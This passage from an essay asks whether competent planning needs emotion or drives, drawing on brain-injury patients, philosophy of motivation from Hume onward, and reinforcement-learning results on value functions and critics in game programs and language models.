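His case is limited evidence, though, because answering a question takes a minute, and Habib doesn't describe the professor completing anything long and unfamiliar after a single instruction. According to one of the early reports on these patients, their actions tended to stop unless somebody kept urging them on. Palmisano and colleagues likewise find that a prompt may get a patient started, but that he often needs more to finish. Habib adds that in some cases prompting doesn't work at all. Drives may therefore matter little for producing a good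 answer but a great deal for finishing a long task.

The professor had also acquired his knowledge over decades in which he wanted to work so much that he got up at three in the morning. His case shows that a person can use such abilities after losing most of his drive, but it doesn't show that he could have acquired them without it.

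## Philosophical arguments from human reasoning to machines

The professor with damage to his basal ganglia could answer hard questions, but he never raised one himself. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason has a similar limit in everyone. People can use it to learn how the world is, but reason alone never moves them to act. Many arguments about whether a thinking machine would need wants of its own start from some version of this claim.

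### Hume's argument and the replies to it

Hume's argument has three premises. First, reasoning produces only beliefs, either about how ideas relate, as in arithmetic, or about matters of fact. Second, a belief moves people to act only if they care about its subject. A woman in Lisbon may know that the direct flight to Oslo lands at eleven, but that won't lead her to book it unless she wants to be there by noon. Third, an agent acts only when something moves it to. Reason therefore can't produce an action alone and has to serve a desire or aversion, which Hume called a passion. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, by Jebari and Lundborg, uses a popular metaphor for this view, in which beliefs are a map, desires are destinations, and improving the map doesn't supply a destination.

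Hume thought that many passions are calm, and that people mistake them for reason because they hardly feel them. His argument also doesn't require the desire to last or to originate with the agent. A travel agent who adopts the woman's goal for an afternoon has the kind of desire it requires. Even if every premise is true, a machine would need only a goal to act, which is much less than the standing drives in reading 3.

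Thomas Nagel rejected the second premise in 1970. He accepted that anyone who acts has a desire, but he held that recognising a reason can produce the desire. Suppose the woman is in Lisbon, where it is hot, and learns that it is snowing in Oslo. She has no present wish for a coat, but she sees that she will need one on Friday, so she packs one. On Nagel's view, recognising this future need is enough to motivate her. A Humean will answer that she already had a general desire to be comfortable later. It is hard to think of an action that would decide between the two views, because a Humean can always suppose a prior desire.

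In 1986 Christine Korsgaard argued that reasons move people only insofar as they are rational. Grief, rage or exhaustion, she noted, can stop people from doing even what they know will get them what they want. Someone who accepts a reason but doesn't act on it may therefore be irrational, so the failure to act doesn't show that reason can't motivate.

### Patients who judge rightly and are not moved

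The philosopher Adina Roskies cited patients with vmPFC damage as evidence against motivational internalism, the claim that moral judgement carries motivation with it. In the strong form described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, anyone who makes a moral judgement must have some motivation to act on it, even if self-interest overrides it. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, called the patients "walking counterexamples" because they have normal moral beliefs but are not inclined to act on them. She argued that internalists could avoid this objection only by weakening their claim until it was no longer interesting.

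Elliot sounded like someone with moral beliefs. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* quotes his answers from the 1985 report. He said it was wrong for a man with three starving children to steal milk, bread and cheese, because the man could have asked or begged for food. He also said it was wrong for a psychiatrist to refuse to treat a shipwreck survivor who had killed his companion for food, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not judge them.

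In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) proposes that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In her model, damage to the vmPFC cuts the path by which moral thought normally triggers emotion and motivation. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories but still have their old ones. Her proposal fits the two adults injured in infancy, who never learned the right answers to social problems. If she is right, the link between moral belief and motivation depends on how the brain happens to be wired.

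Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that such people may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only to report what others think, or may be motivated after all. Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients' concepts and reasoning are intact, but he doubted that they believe the moral claims they reason with. Someone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replied that this can't explain how the patients answer a direct question, such as whether it is wrong to sell human beings, because to answer it they need a premise they believe.

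Cholbi also argued that the patients have trouble inferring what other people think and feel, and may therefore be unreliable about their own beliefs. But Roskies points out that in the research Cholbi cited, the patients passed ordinary tests of understanding that others can hold false beliefs. They did badly only when they had to judge how a social blunder would make someone feel.

Roskies has the better argument in this exchange, but her claim that the patients have no motivation is weaker. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the evidence doesn't show this. She thinks the patients form weaker judgements about what they ought to do while deliberating, and that their standing desires for larger and quicker rewards then outweigh these judgements. The patients who made less effort when someone else would benefit also seem to have had reduced motivation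 rather than none. Leary's appeal to quick rewards is less convincing, since such patients played the Iowa game normally once Fellows and Farah had reshuffled the decks.

The patients' moral judgements may not be quite normal either. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* cites a study in which vmPFC patients gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than other people did, giving more weight to the total good that would result. This weakens Roskies's claim that they answer moral questions as healthy people do.

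Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, points out that vmPFC patients neglect their own interests as well as other people's. She concludes that they may be blind to norms in general, so that their moral statements are not sincere judgements. Much of her evidence comes from psychopaths, who did not distinguish moral rules from conventions in an experiment by James Blair. She says that vmPFC patients are also insensitive to the distinction, but Roskies says they can draw it and cites Saver and Damasio's tests of Elliot.

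Jasser's observation about self-interest matters more for practical reasoning than the dispute about morality does. Elliot's bankruptcy was a failure of prudence, and some patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad. Korsgaard could call these people irrational and keep her theory. But if people can judge what is best without being moved to do it, a machine might give excellent advice about what to do without any tendency to act on it.

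### Deciding what to ignore

Another argument is that a reasoner without emotion would never finish thinking. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with three imaginary robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. Dennett took this to be a form of the frame problem, an older puzzle in AI about how a system can know what an action leaves unchanged.

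Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions solve the problem of deciding what is relevant for people. Fear directs attention to a bomb and away from the colour of the walls before any reasoning starts. Damasio gives somatic markers a similar role, and his patient Elliot, who compared restaurants' seating plans and menus, does seem to have lost such a filter.

Any planner has to ignore almost everything. If a plan has six steps with ten options at each, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible plans. A planner that considers only two options at each step has 2⁶ = 64 plans to compare. But if it picks the two at random, the chance that the best plan is among the 64 is (2/10)⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. A useful filter on options must therefore contain information about what matters for the goal.

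This supports reading 1, on which something must rank the options, and for some designs it supports reading 2, which requires an internal value signal. It doesn't support reading 4, because a system that had learned which options tend to work could discard the rest without feeling anything. Even a crude rule, such as taking the first restaurant with a free table, would have got Elliot to dinner. A timer would have got the third robot into the room, although it would not have determined what the robot should do there.

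A defender of emotion can reply that such rules fail in unfamiliar situations, where emotions are more flexible. That is true of fixed rules, but a learned filter can also carry over to new cases, and emotions do not always pick out what is relevant. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, describes a proofreader who comes across the word "island" and loses his place because pleasant but irrelevant memories of a Caribbean holiday flood in.

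### Feeling as the currency of choice

People also have to compare very different things, such as a cheaper ticket and a better night's sleep. Carruthers reports a growing view that they do this using valence, the good or bad aspect of emotions, moods and felt desires. Valence provides a common scale, at least for intuitive choices, which people make without explicit argument. A person imagines the alternatives, responds to each, and generally picks the one with the highest overall valence. If the result is better or worse than expected, the difference changes the stored value, much as each card changed the running estimate of a deck.

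Carruthers's account fits reading 2 better than reading 4, although it sounds like reading 4. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is, and he rejects the rival theory that it is a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!". If negative valence were a command to have less of an experience, we would expect people to look away from a gruesome accident. Many stare at it, which makes sense if negative valence represents the accident as bad and therefore worth knowing about.

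Carruthers also holds that valence need not be conscious, because it can attach to a memory that a person is not yet aware of and draw their attention to it. Even without consciousness, valence is still a quantity that tracks value and guides choice, learning and attention. In animals, it tracks what has helped them survive and reproduce, or things they have learned to associate with that. A machine's signal would track something else, but it could play the same role in choice.

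If valence represents value, it doesn't fit neatly into Hume's division between belief and desire, because it can be mistaken like a belief but guides choice like a desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes emotional desires from goals, and thinks many philosophers confuse the two. His distinction allows for an agent that has goals but no emotional desires, even if humans are not like that.

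Other researchers disagree about how much of human choice depends on such a scale. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposes that affect (emotional feeling in a broad sense) is the only form of value that drives action. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denies that any universal scale exists and suggests that people compare options only by narrower standards, which may depend on their goals or current state. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the scale but acknowledges the further objection that some routes to action bypass value altogether. If the critics are right, competent human planning doesn't depend on one central value signal, and it would be odd to insist that a machine must have one.

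The philosopher Julia Haas argues that minds are evaluative throughout. Drawing on reinforcement learning, she thinks that assigning value affects what people notice and remember as well as what they choose. If so, no injury could remove all valuation and leave the rest of the mind intact, which may be why none of the patients reasoned without valuing anything. Her view makes reading 2 more plausible for minds like ours. It supports readings 3 and 4 less, because a system can assign values without feeling them and can do so to serve someone else's goal.

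### Imagining oneself in the future

Philip Gerrans thinks instead that the patients can no longer use mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine living through one's future. In an example from *Feeling the future* (Gerrans and Sander, 2013), a traveller chooses between a flight and a ferry by imagining the lurching deck and the smell of overflowing toilets. Elliot could list options and foresee their consequences, but on this account he couldn't imagine living through them.

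In 2010 Gerrans and Kennett argued that moral judgement itself requires this ability. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* replies that Elliot's trouble may have had little to do with imagining himself, since he also had to be pressed to choose for the man whose wife was dying. It also cites H.M., a patient who could form almost no new memories but kept high moral standards. He said he could not have become a neurosurgeon because blood might spurt onto his glasses and make him harm a patient. H.M. is an imperfect counterexample, because his brain damage was in a different area from Elliot's and he may have kept some ability to imagine his future.

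Gerrans's proposal began as an alternative to emotional explanations, but later versions include emotion. Gerrans and Sander say that mental time travel lets people weigh present and future in the same "affective currency". Gerrans and Kennett (2017), in *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, likewise say that mental time travel requires "affective sampling" of possible futures. The main difference from Damasio's account is then that the emotion comes from an imagined episode rather than being attached to an option. The evidence against "myopia for the future", such as the patients' normal willingness to wait for rewards, also counts against the proposal.

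Someone who accepts Gerrans's account of the patients can still doubt that it applies to machines. Planning requires representing and comparing possible futures, but a chess program does this many moves ahead without imagining itself in any of them.

### Where new desires come from

Jebari and Lundborg apply Hume's division between beliefs and desires to machines and reach a fairly reassuring conclusion. They start from a difference in how the two change. A person who believes that it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can confirm a wish for rain. An agent can therefore gain new beliefs by observing the world, but a new desire has to come from a desire it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

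They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive, because together with the belief that there is salad nearby it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, has only the desire to reach a winning position on a digital board. This can produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but no desires about anything beyond the board. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, they say, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

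A general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, needs productive desires. Jebari and Lundborg argue that an unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so a specialised machine can't become a general agent just by becoming more intelligent. They use this argument against a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which agency emerges spontaneously. They admit that developers might build a general agent while believing it is specialised, but they think this is unlikely.

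*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* explains how training could give a machine its first desire, even if desires come only from within. A network that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up with something like a desire to win, because training has altered the network itself. Jebari and Lundborg could count training as an outside influence, but the reply notes that one could just as well count both the network and the process that updates it as part of the agent, in which case the new desire would come from inside.

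Little reassurance remains wherever one draws the boundary, because developers train nearly all modern systems, and sufficiently varied training might produce productive desires that nobody intended. According to a comment published with the reply, a language model may also pick up agency by learning to predict text written by people, who are agents. Jebari and Lundborg also side with Hume without arguing against the alternative. If Nagel is right that recognising a reason can create a desire, a machine that reasoned well enough might acquire new desires by thinking.

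Their argument makes it implausible that a chess program would start to want money merely by getting better at chess. It also suggests how a machine could be general without having many aims. A disposition to carry out whatever a user asks can direct behaviour in almost any situation, so it counts as highly productive by their definition. An agent with only this desire would pursue nothing until somebody gave it a task.

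### From an injured brain to a designed system

The popular argument from the patients to AI has two steps. The first is that people need emotional signals to decide well, because the patients lost theirs and decided badly. The second is that any competent agent therefore needs them too. The evidence for the first step is mixed, but the second would be doubtful even if the first were certain. Human brains evolved with emotional systems, and their other parts came to rely on what those systems supply. Damage to the emotional systems deprives the other parts of an input they depend on, but that is no reason to think that an agent built differently would need the same input.

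*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* similarly argues that, in the case of moral judgement, even a firm correlation in humans does not establish a necessary connection. The paper cites the philosopher Richard Boyd, who holds that people discover what helps or harms others partly through sympathy. On this view, a person without sympathy would be a poorer judge of right and wrong, but only because of how humans acquire this knowledge. Roskies's account of the patients has the same implication, since a designer could connect judgement to action in some other way.

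Injuries in infancy provide the best evidence for the other side. The two adults who were hurt before the age of 16 months had decades to develop another way of making decisions, yet in some respects they were worse off than Elliot. If an alternative were easy to develop, one might expect a growing brain to have developed it. But apart from the damage, their brains had the same parts and overall organization as other human brains. Their cases suggest that a brain organized this way has no good substitute for the damaged region, which is a narrower conclusion than that no other organization could work.

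Brain injuries can still suggest what a designer should look for. The patients' difficulties may point to jobs that every planner has to do, such as revising old values, ending deliberation and turning a judgement into an action. A machine might do these jobs with different parts, just as an electric car supplies its motor with energy without a fuel pump. To show that a machine needs a particular part for one of these jobs, researchers would have to argue from the task itself or test the machine with that part removed or disabled.

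Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from text by people whose own decisions relied on emotion. They may have absorbed some of that reliance along with the reasoning. Experiments on the models can show whether this has happened, which studies of patients can't do.

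## Planning algorithms with and without a value function

Looking at what a task requires can show whether a planner needs a part that assigns values. Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to an office in a large building. At each of ten junctions it can turn left, turn right or go straight on, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. Suppose the robot also has a perfect model of the building, which predicts where each plan ends, how long it takes and how much battery it uses. These predictions don't rank the office above the boiler room. The robot can't choose until something scores the endings, even if the score is only 1 for the office and 0 for everywhere else.

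With ten junctions, the robot can wait until a plan is complete before scoring it. A computer that checks a million plans a second would finish in about 0.06 seconds. With thirty junctions there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ plans, and the same computer would need six and a half years.

The robot could save time by keeping only the ten best partial plans after each junction, a method called beam search. Each partial plan has three continuations, so the robot evaluates at most 30 per junction, or 900 over the whole trip. But it must now score unfinished plans, and a poor scoring method can make it miss the best plan. Suppose it scores partial plans by their distance from the office, which is directly overhead on the next floor, while the only lift is at the far end of the corridor. Every step towards the lift makes the score worse, so the robot may discard all the routes that work.

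Some methods don't need to score partial plans. If the building has only 200 junctions, most of those 2 × 10¹⁴ plans pass through the same places repeatedly. The robot can search outwards from its starting point, exploring each junction at most once. It will find the shortest route within 200 × 3 = 600 checks, using only a test for whether it has reached the office. This is evidence against reading 2, which requires an internal value signal, unless a bare test for success counts as one. The method becomes impractical when there are too many situations to visit. If the robot has 40 parcels, each delivered or not, there are 200 × 2⁴⁰ situations, again about 2 × 10¹⁴.

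A designer can also divide the trip into three stretches of ten junctions by naming two places to pass through. That leaves 3 × 59,049 = 177,147 plans to check. The designer has to know which places lie on a good route, but the planner does not have to store that knowledge as a value function.

### What a good policy reveals about value

A function called Q is closely related to the value function V(s). It gives the reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action first:

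Q_π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow π ]

V is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy π takes each one. An agent that has Q can choose well without looking ahead, because it only has to compare the Q-values of the available actions.

For one kind of ideal agent, the policy and these values are two forms of the same information. This agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, and a number τ, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives the relation for τ = 1, and *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) gives the general form:

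log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Q and V here include the future bonuses, and V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose τ is 1 and, at some junction, turning left is worth 6, going straight on 5 and turning right 3. Then V is log(e⁶ + e⁵ + e³), or about 6.35. The robot turns left 70.5% of the time, goes straight on 25.9% and turns right 3.5%. Someone who knew only these percentages could work out that turning left is worth one point more than going straight on, because the natural logarithm of 70.5/25.9 is about 1.

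A good policy therefore carries information about value even if its designers never gave it a value function. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) observes that the raw scores a language model gives to possible next tokens are its implied Q-values. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes those scores from an ordinary model and trains them further as Q-values. But it notes that only the differences between the scores have to be right, and that the implied V can be arbitrarily wrong. If the robot's three options were worth 106, 105 and 103, it would choose as before. Its choices at a junction show which direction it rates highest, but not whether the trip is going well.

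The identity is also weak evidence that a system evaluates anything, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward. For example, a robot that keeps circling the same block is optimal if it is rewarded for turning left. For any policy π, setting the reward for each action to τ log π(a|s) makes V zero everywhere and Q equal to the reward, so the identity holds. *Direct Value Optimization* proves that a language model is an optimal Q-function under some reward, but the proof would also apply to an untrained model that produces gibberish.

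The result is more informative if someone fixes the reward in advance. A robot that reliably delivers parcels in unfamiliar buildings must somehow distinguish junctions where turning left is better from those where turning right is better. It might do this with an estimate of value or with a large number of learned habits. Researchers can test whether the estimate matters by removing it.

### Go and chess programs with parts removed

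AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a policy network to propose moves. It judged positions both with a value network and by playing quick simulated games to the end to see who won. In their 2016 paper on the program, David Silver and colleagues tested versions that used only one of these methods. The version with only the value network was still stronger than any other Go program, but the full version won at least 95% of its games against the reduced ones. The version without the value network still evaluated positions, since the simulated games also produced a score.

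*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a tournament that included reduced versions of two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The policy-only version plays whichever move its policy output favours. The value-only version tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position with the highest estimated value. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

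| Program | Policy only | Value only | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In both AlphaZero and Leela, value alone was better than policy alone, and the full program was far better than either. Comparing value with policy this way isn't quite fair, because the value-only version examines about 30 positions per move and the policy-only version examines one. Leela's policy alone was 300 points stronger than AlphaZero's value alone, so a program that picks moves without a value estimate can be stronger than one that uses only a value estimate. However, AlphaZero computes both outputs with one network, so ignoring the value output may leave much of the evaluation inside the network intact.

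Ruoss and colleagues also trained new networks to play without any search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their largest network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached an online blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. The network dispenses only with search and depends entirely on values, though it is sometimes described as playing without planning.

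To see how well a network could play without predicting values, Ruoss and colleagues trained a small one to copy Stockfish's best move. It solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that predicted the value of each move. The value-predicting network had about 30 times as many training examples, but it still led by about 250 Elo points when both had the same number. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the copying network did worse because its training data showed only the best move and not how good the others were. They think most of the gap would have closed if it had learned from Stockfish's ratings of all the moves. It could then play well without estimating values itself, but only because Stockfish had already estimated them.

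The value-predicting networks also sometimes failed to make progress in overwhelmingly winning positions, where several moves all had a predicted chance of winning near 100%. In one game, the network passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five, and such indecision could turn a win into a draw. This looks a little like Damasio's "flat" landscape, in which no option stands out. But the network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't stick to a plan. Finer value estimates would have helped it finish the game, as would a memory of its plan.

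### Language models trained without a critic

In most reinforcement learning, researchers train a value function, or critic, alongside the policy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that language models are an exception, and that methods without a critic have become the default for them. The best known is GRPO. In its full form, it divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

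advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right and score 1 each, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

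The average of 0.25 is a rough estimate of value, since it approximates the model's chance of success at the start of the problem. But GRPO has no estimate for any later point, so if a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, all ten steps get −0.58.

This crude method worked very well for the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes how the company used GRPO to train R1-Zero from its existing model V3, without worked examples. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Solving such problems takes many steps in the right order, so a system can learn to plan to a high standard without a critic.

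### The return of critics

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show in *VAPO* why so many developers had given up on critics. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in several ways and tested each version on the same competition. The version trained with a standard critic, which was an unreliable value function, scored 5. Models of the same size trained without a critic had scored much higher, 47 with GRPO and 50 with an improved method, DAPO.

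Part of the trouble was that the critic started as a copy of a network trained to grade finished answers, so its forecasts for unfinished ones were biased. The usual settings also shrank the final grade's influence by 5% per token, leaving only about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) after 100 tokens, so the critic learned mainly from its own bad forecasts. Yue and colleagues trained the critic before using it, stopped shrinking the final grade's influence and made several other changes. The score rose to 60, but it fell back to 11 when they left out the advance training.

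The critic may not account for all of the ten-point lead over DAPO, because Yue and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without this training, the model scored 54.

Others explain the failure of critics differently. Li and colleagues attribute it to large, noisy policy updates, and find that the instability lessens when each update is small. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that the critic's task is too hard to do in one pass. When they trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the large ones were hardly more accurate than the small ones. They then had critics write out their reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. This made accuracy improve with size, although each round of training took about 2.1 times the resources.

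Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a far stronger model than the one in training, to predict whether unfinished answers would succeed. Its error was about two and a half times that of their trained critic, even when GPT-5 was told the size and average success of the model in training. A value function has to predict how a particular agent will do from its current state, and general knowledge of mathematics isn't enough for that.

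Critics are most attractive when the model works as an agent, for example when it fixes software bugs over hundreds of steps. Some attempts take far longer than others, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest in the group. With a critic, training can use each attempt as soon as it ends. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, which was used in training the open model GLM-5.2. The following table compares critics with the best critic-free method in each set of tests.

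| Work | Test | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| Shan and colleagues | Average of six mathematics tests | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| Hou and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| Hou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

These results come from papers presenting a new critic, so they probably show critics at their best. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports more mixed results from a simplified version of Hou and colleagues' method that omits the extensive advance training of the critic. GRPO did better on problems the model answers in one response, while the method with a critic did better on tasks with many rounds of action. At a larger scale, *S3AC* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model kept its gains with a critic, whereas the critic-free methods tested declined after early progress.

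*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. It varied the number of attempts that went into each update. When a model was learning to carry out tasks on a computer's command line, training with a critic scored up to 5.9 points higher than training without one at 128 or 512 attempts per update. With 128 attempts, it reached the same score as GRPO, which has no critic, did with 512, and took 91 hours of processor time rather than 342. At 2,048 attempts, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less computing.

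Training without a critic takes more attempts as tasks get longer. In a simulated pendulum-control task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a method that relied heavily on its critic when the task had 5 steps, 256 when it had 25 steps, and 65,536 when it had 200. In a harder 200-step simulation, in which a robot cheetah learns to run, two of the three methods with critics were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update, the most that Wei and colleagues tried. These results broadly support Sutskever's remark to Patel that one can do without value functions, but more slowly. On long tasks, training without one may be too slow to be practical.

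### Valuation during training and valuation at run time

All these critics are used during training. This lets Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, give the critic the correct answer or the grading rubric, which the model never receives. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise lets the critic use a worked solution or the grades of other attempts. Such a critic could not help the finished model with a new problem, because nobody would have the solution to give the critic.

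Systems therefore differ in when they use explicit values. AlphaZero uses them both to learn and to choose moves. Ruoss and colleagues' main network was trained on Stockfish's values and predicts its own values when it plays. A language model trained with a critic used a value function only during training, and R1-Zero had no separate value network at any stage. R1-Zero still improved at run time, and its AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and its final answer was chosen simply by counting which one was most common.

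Every method in this comparison relies on evaluation somewhere. GRPO needs a grader to mark the answers, and the network that copied Stockfish's moves relied on the engine's earlier ranking of them. The evaluation can happen outside the agent and before it acts, as when the delivery robot's designer chose the places on its route. This supports reading 1, on which something must rank the options, but counts against a version of reading 2 that requires a separate value function in the finished agent.

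A weaker version of reading 2 still holds. A language model that writes "this approach isn't working" and starts again has judged its own progress without a separate component for doing so. Training may also give the policy internal value signals that nobody designed, and researchers have looked for these in trained models.

### Machines with built-in drives

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed designing drives into a machine from the start in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His planner has a world model that predicts the results of actions and an "intrinsic cost" module that scores the agent's discomfort in each predicted situation. The designers set this module, and learning can't alter it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. To plan, the agent tries out sequences of actions in the world model and adjusts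 them until the predicted cost is low.

The split between a fixed source of cost and a learned forecast resembles Marblestone's division of the brain into a hardwired steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. LeCun thinks such machines would have a kind of emotion, arising from the intrinsic cost or from the critic's predictions. His paper is a proposal and doesn't test the complete design.

LeCun's planner needs some kind of cost function, because its world model alone would give it no reason to prefer any plan. For the delivery robot, the cost could simply be the number of parcels still to deliver, which falls to zero when the job is done. An intrinsic cost stays active between jobs, which makes it a standing drive of the kind reading 3 describes. Such a drive could be useful for a machine that has to look after itself or decide what to learn without instructions, but it isn't necessary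 for planning a delivery.

In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building robots that maintain homeostasis, regulating their own internal condition as living things do to survive. They suggested that something like feelings could then motivate a robot and help it adapt to change. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested a simple version of the idea in a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits.

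The digits could affect the network's own learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network. Digits 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits 0 to 4 could lower it. After every 100 images, the network identified a digit and could accept or reject its effect. It simulated learning from recent images at the current rate and at the altered rate, then chose the rate that gave better accuracy. If it misread the digit, it could predict the wrong effect and make a bad choice.

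Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two random digits during training, so that every image of a 0 might now count as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. Up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the two were about equally accurate. At 500 swaps, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed erratically. The results were similar with pictures of clothing.

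The self-regulating network also performed well when calm periods alternated with periods of rapid change. It raised its learning rate quickly when the swaps became frequent but lowered it slowly afterwards. The task resembles the Iowa game in that the learner has to revise a lesson that is no longer true. The learning rate works much like α, which sets how much the latest card counts in the running estimate of a deck's value.

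Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to giving the network "skin in the game", and they distinguish this from reinforcement learning because the aim is to keep functioning, not to collect reward. But the network chooses by comparing two accuracy scores, so it has a simple value signal. They also didn't compare the network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. A better control would be a network that tries a higher and a lower learning rate every 100 images and keeps whichever works better, with no digits that can help or harm it. If that network adapted just as well, the advantage would come from a flexible learning rate rather than from having anything at stake.

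## How language models behave on gambling tasks and tests of preference

Language models can play the Iowa Gambling Task as text, so researchers can compare them directly with people. A model has no body, so it has no sweat response and could not have built up bodily markers in childhood. If good play depended on bodily signals, models should play badly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five models: GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models played three games, and 120 young people in Xi'an played each game for comparison. The researchers changed the wording and payoffs to make the published versions harder for a model to recall. In the Iowa game, the decks became treasure chests, the dollars became points, and play lasted 80 rounds.

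All five models beat the people at the Iowa game by 1.1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Every model except GPT-4o came close to two standard algorithms for this kind of problem, one that favours options it has tried too rarely to judge and one that usually takes the best option so far but sometimes picks at random. In the last ten rounds, people still chose from the bad decks 38% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and less than 5% for the other four models.

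The models also settled on different good decks. Claude made 88% of its last choices from deck D, where penalties are rare but large. o4-mini made 80% from deck C, where penalties are frequent but small. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties come. But a shared tendency to avoid frequent penalties can't explain why o4-mini and DeepSeek preferred deck C. Both decks pay the same in the long run, so a player who has found one loses nothing by staying with it.

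### Bets and changing rules

In the second game, the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of her points. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same as people, and Gemini scored lower. All the models almost always guessed the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was close.

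People bet little when the odds were poor and more as they improved. The models changed their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek bet around 90% whatever the odds. Li and colleagues note that in people, failure to adjust to risk is a common sign of conditions such as addiction. But in this task, betting around 90% every time is close to the strategy with the highest expected score. That is sensible when only points in a game are at stake, though it would be reckless with savings. With six red boxes and four blue, someone who bets 95 of her 100 points on red ends up with 195 points 60% of the time and 5 points otherwise, an average of 119. A bet of 25 points averages only 105 but leaves her with at least 75.

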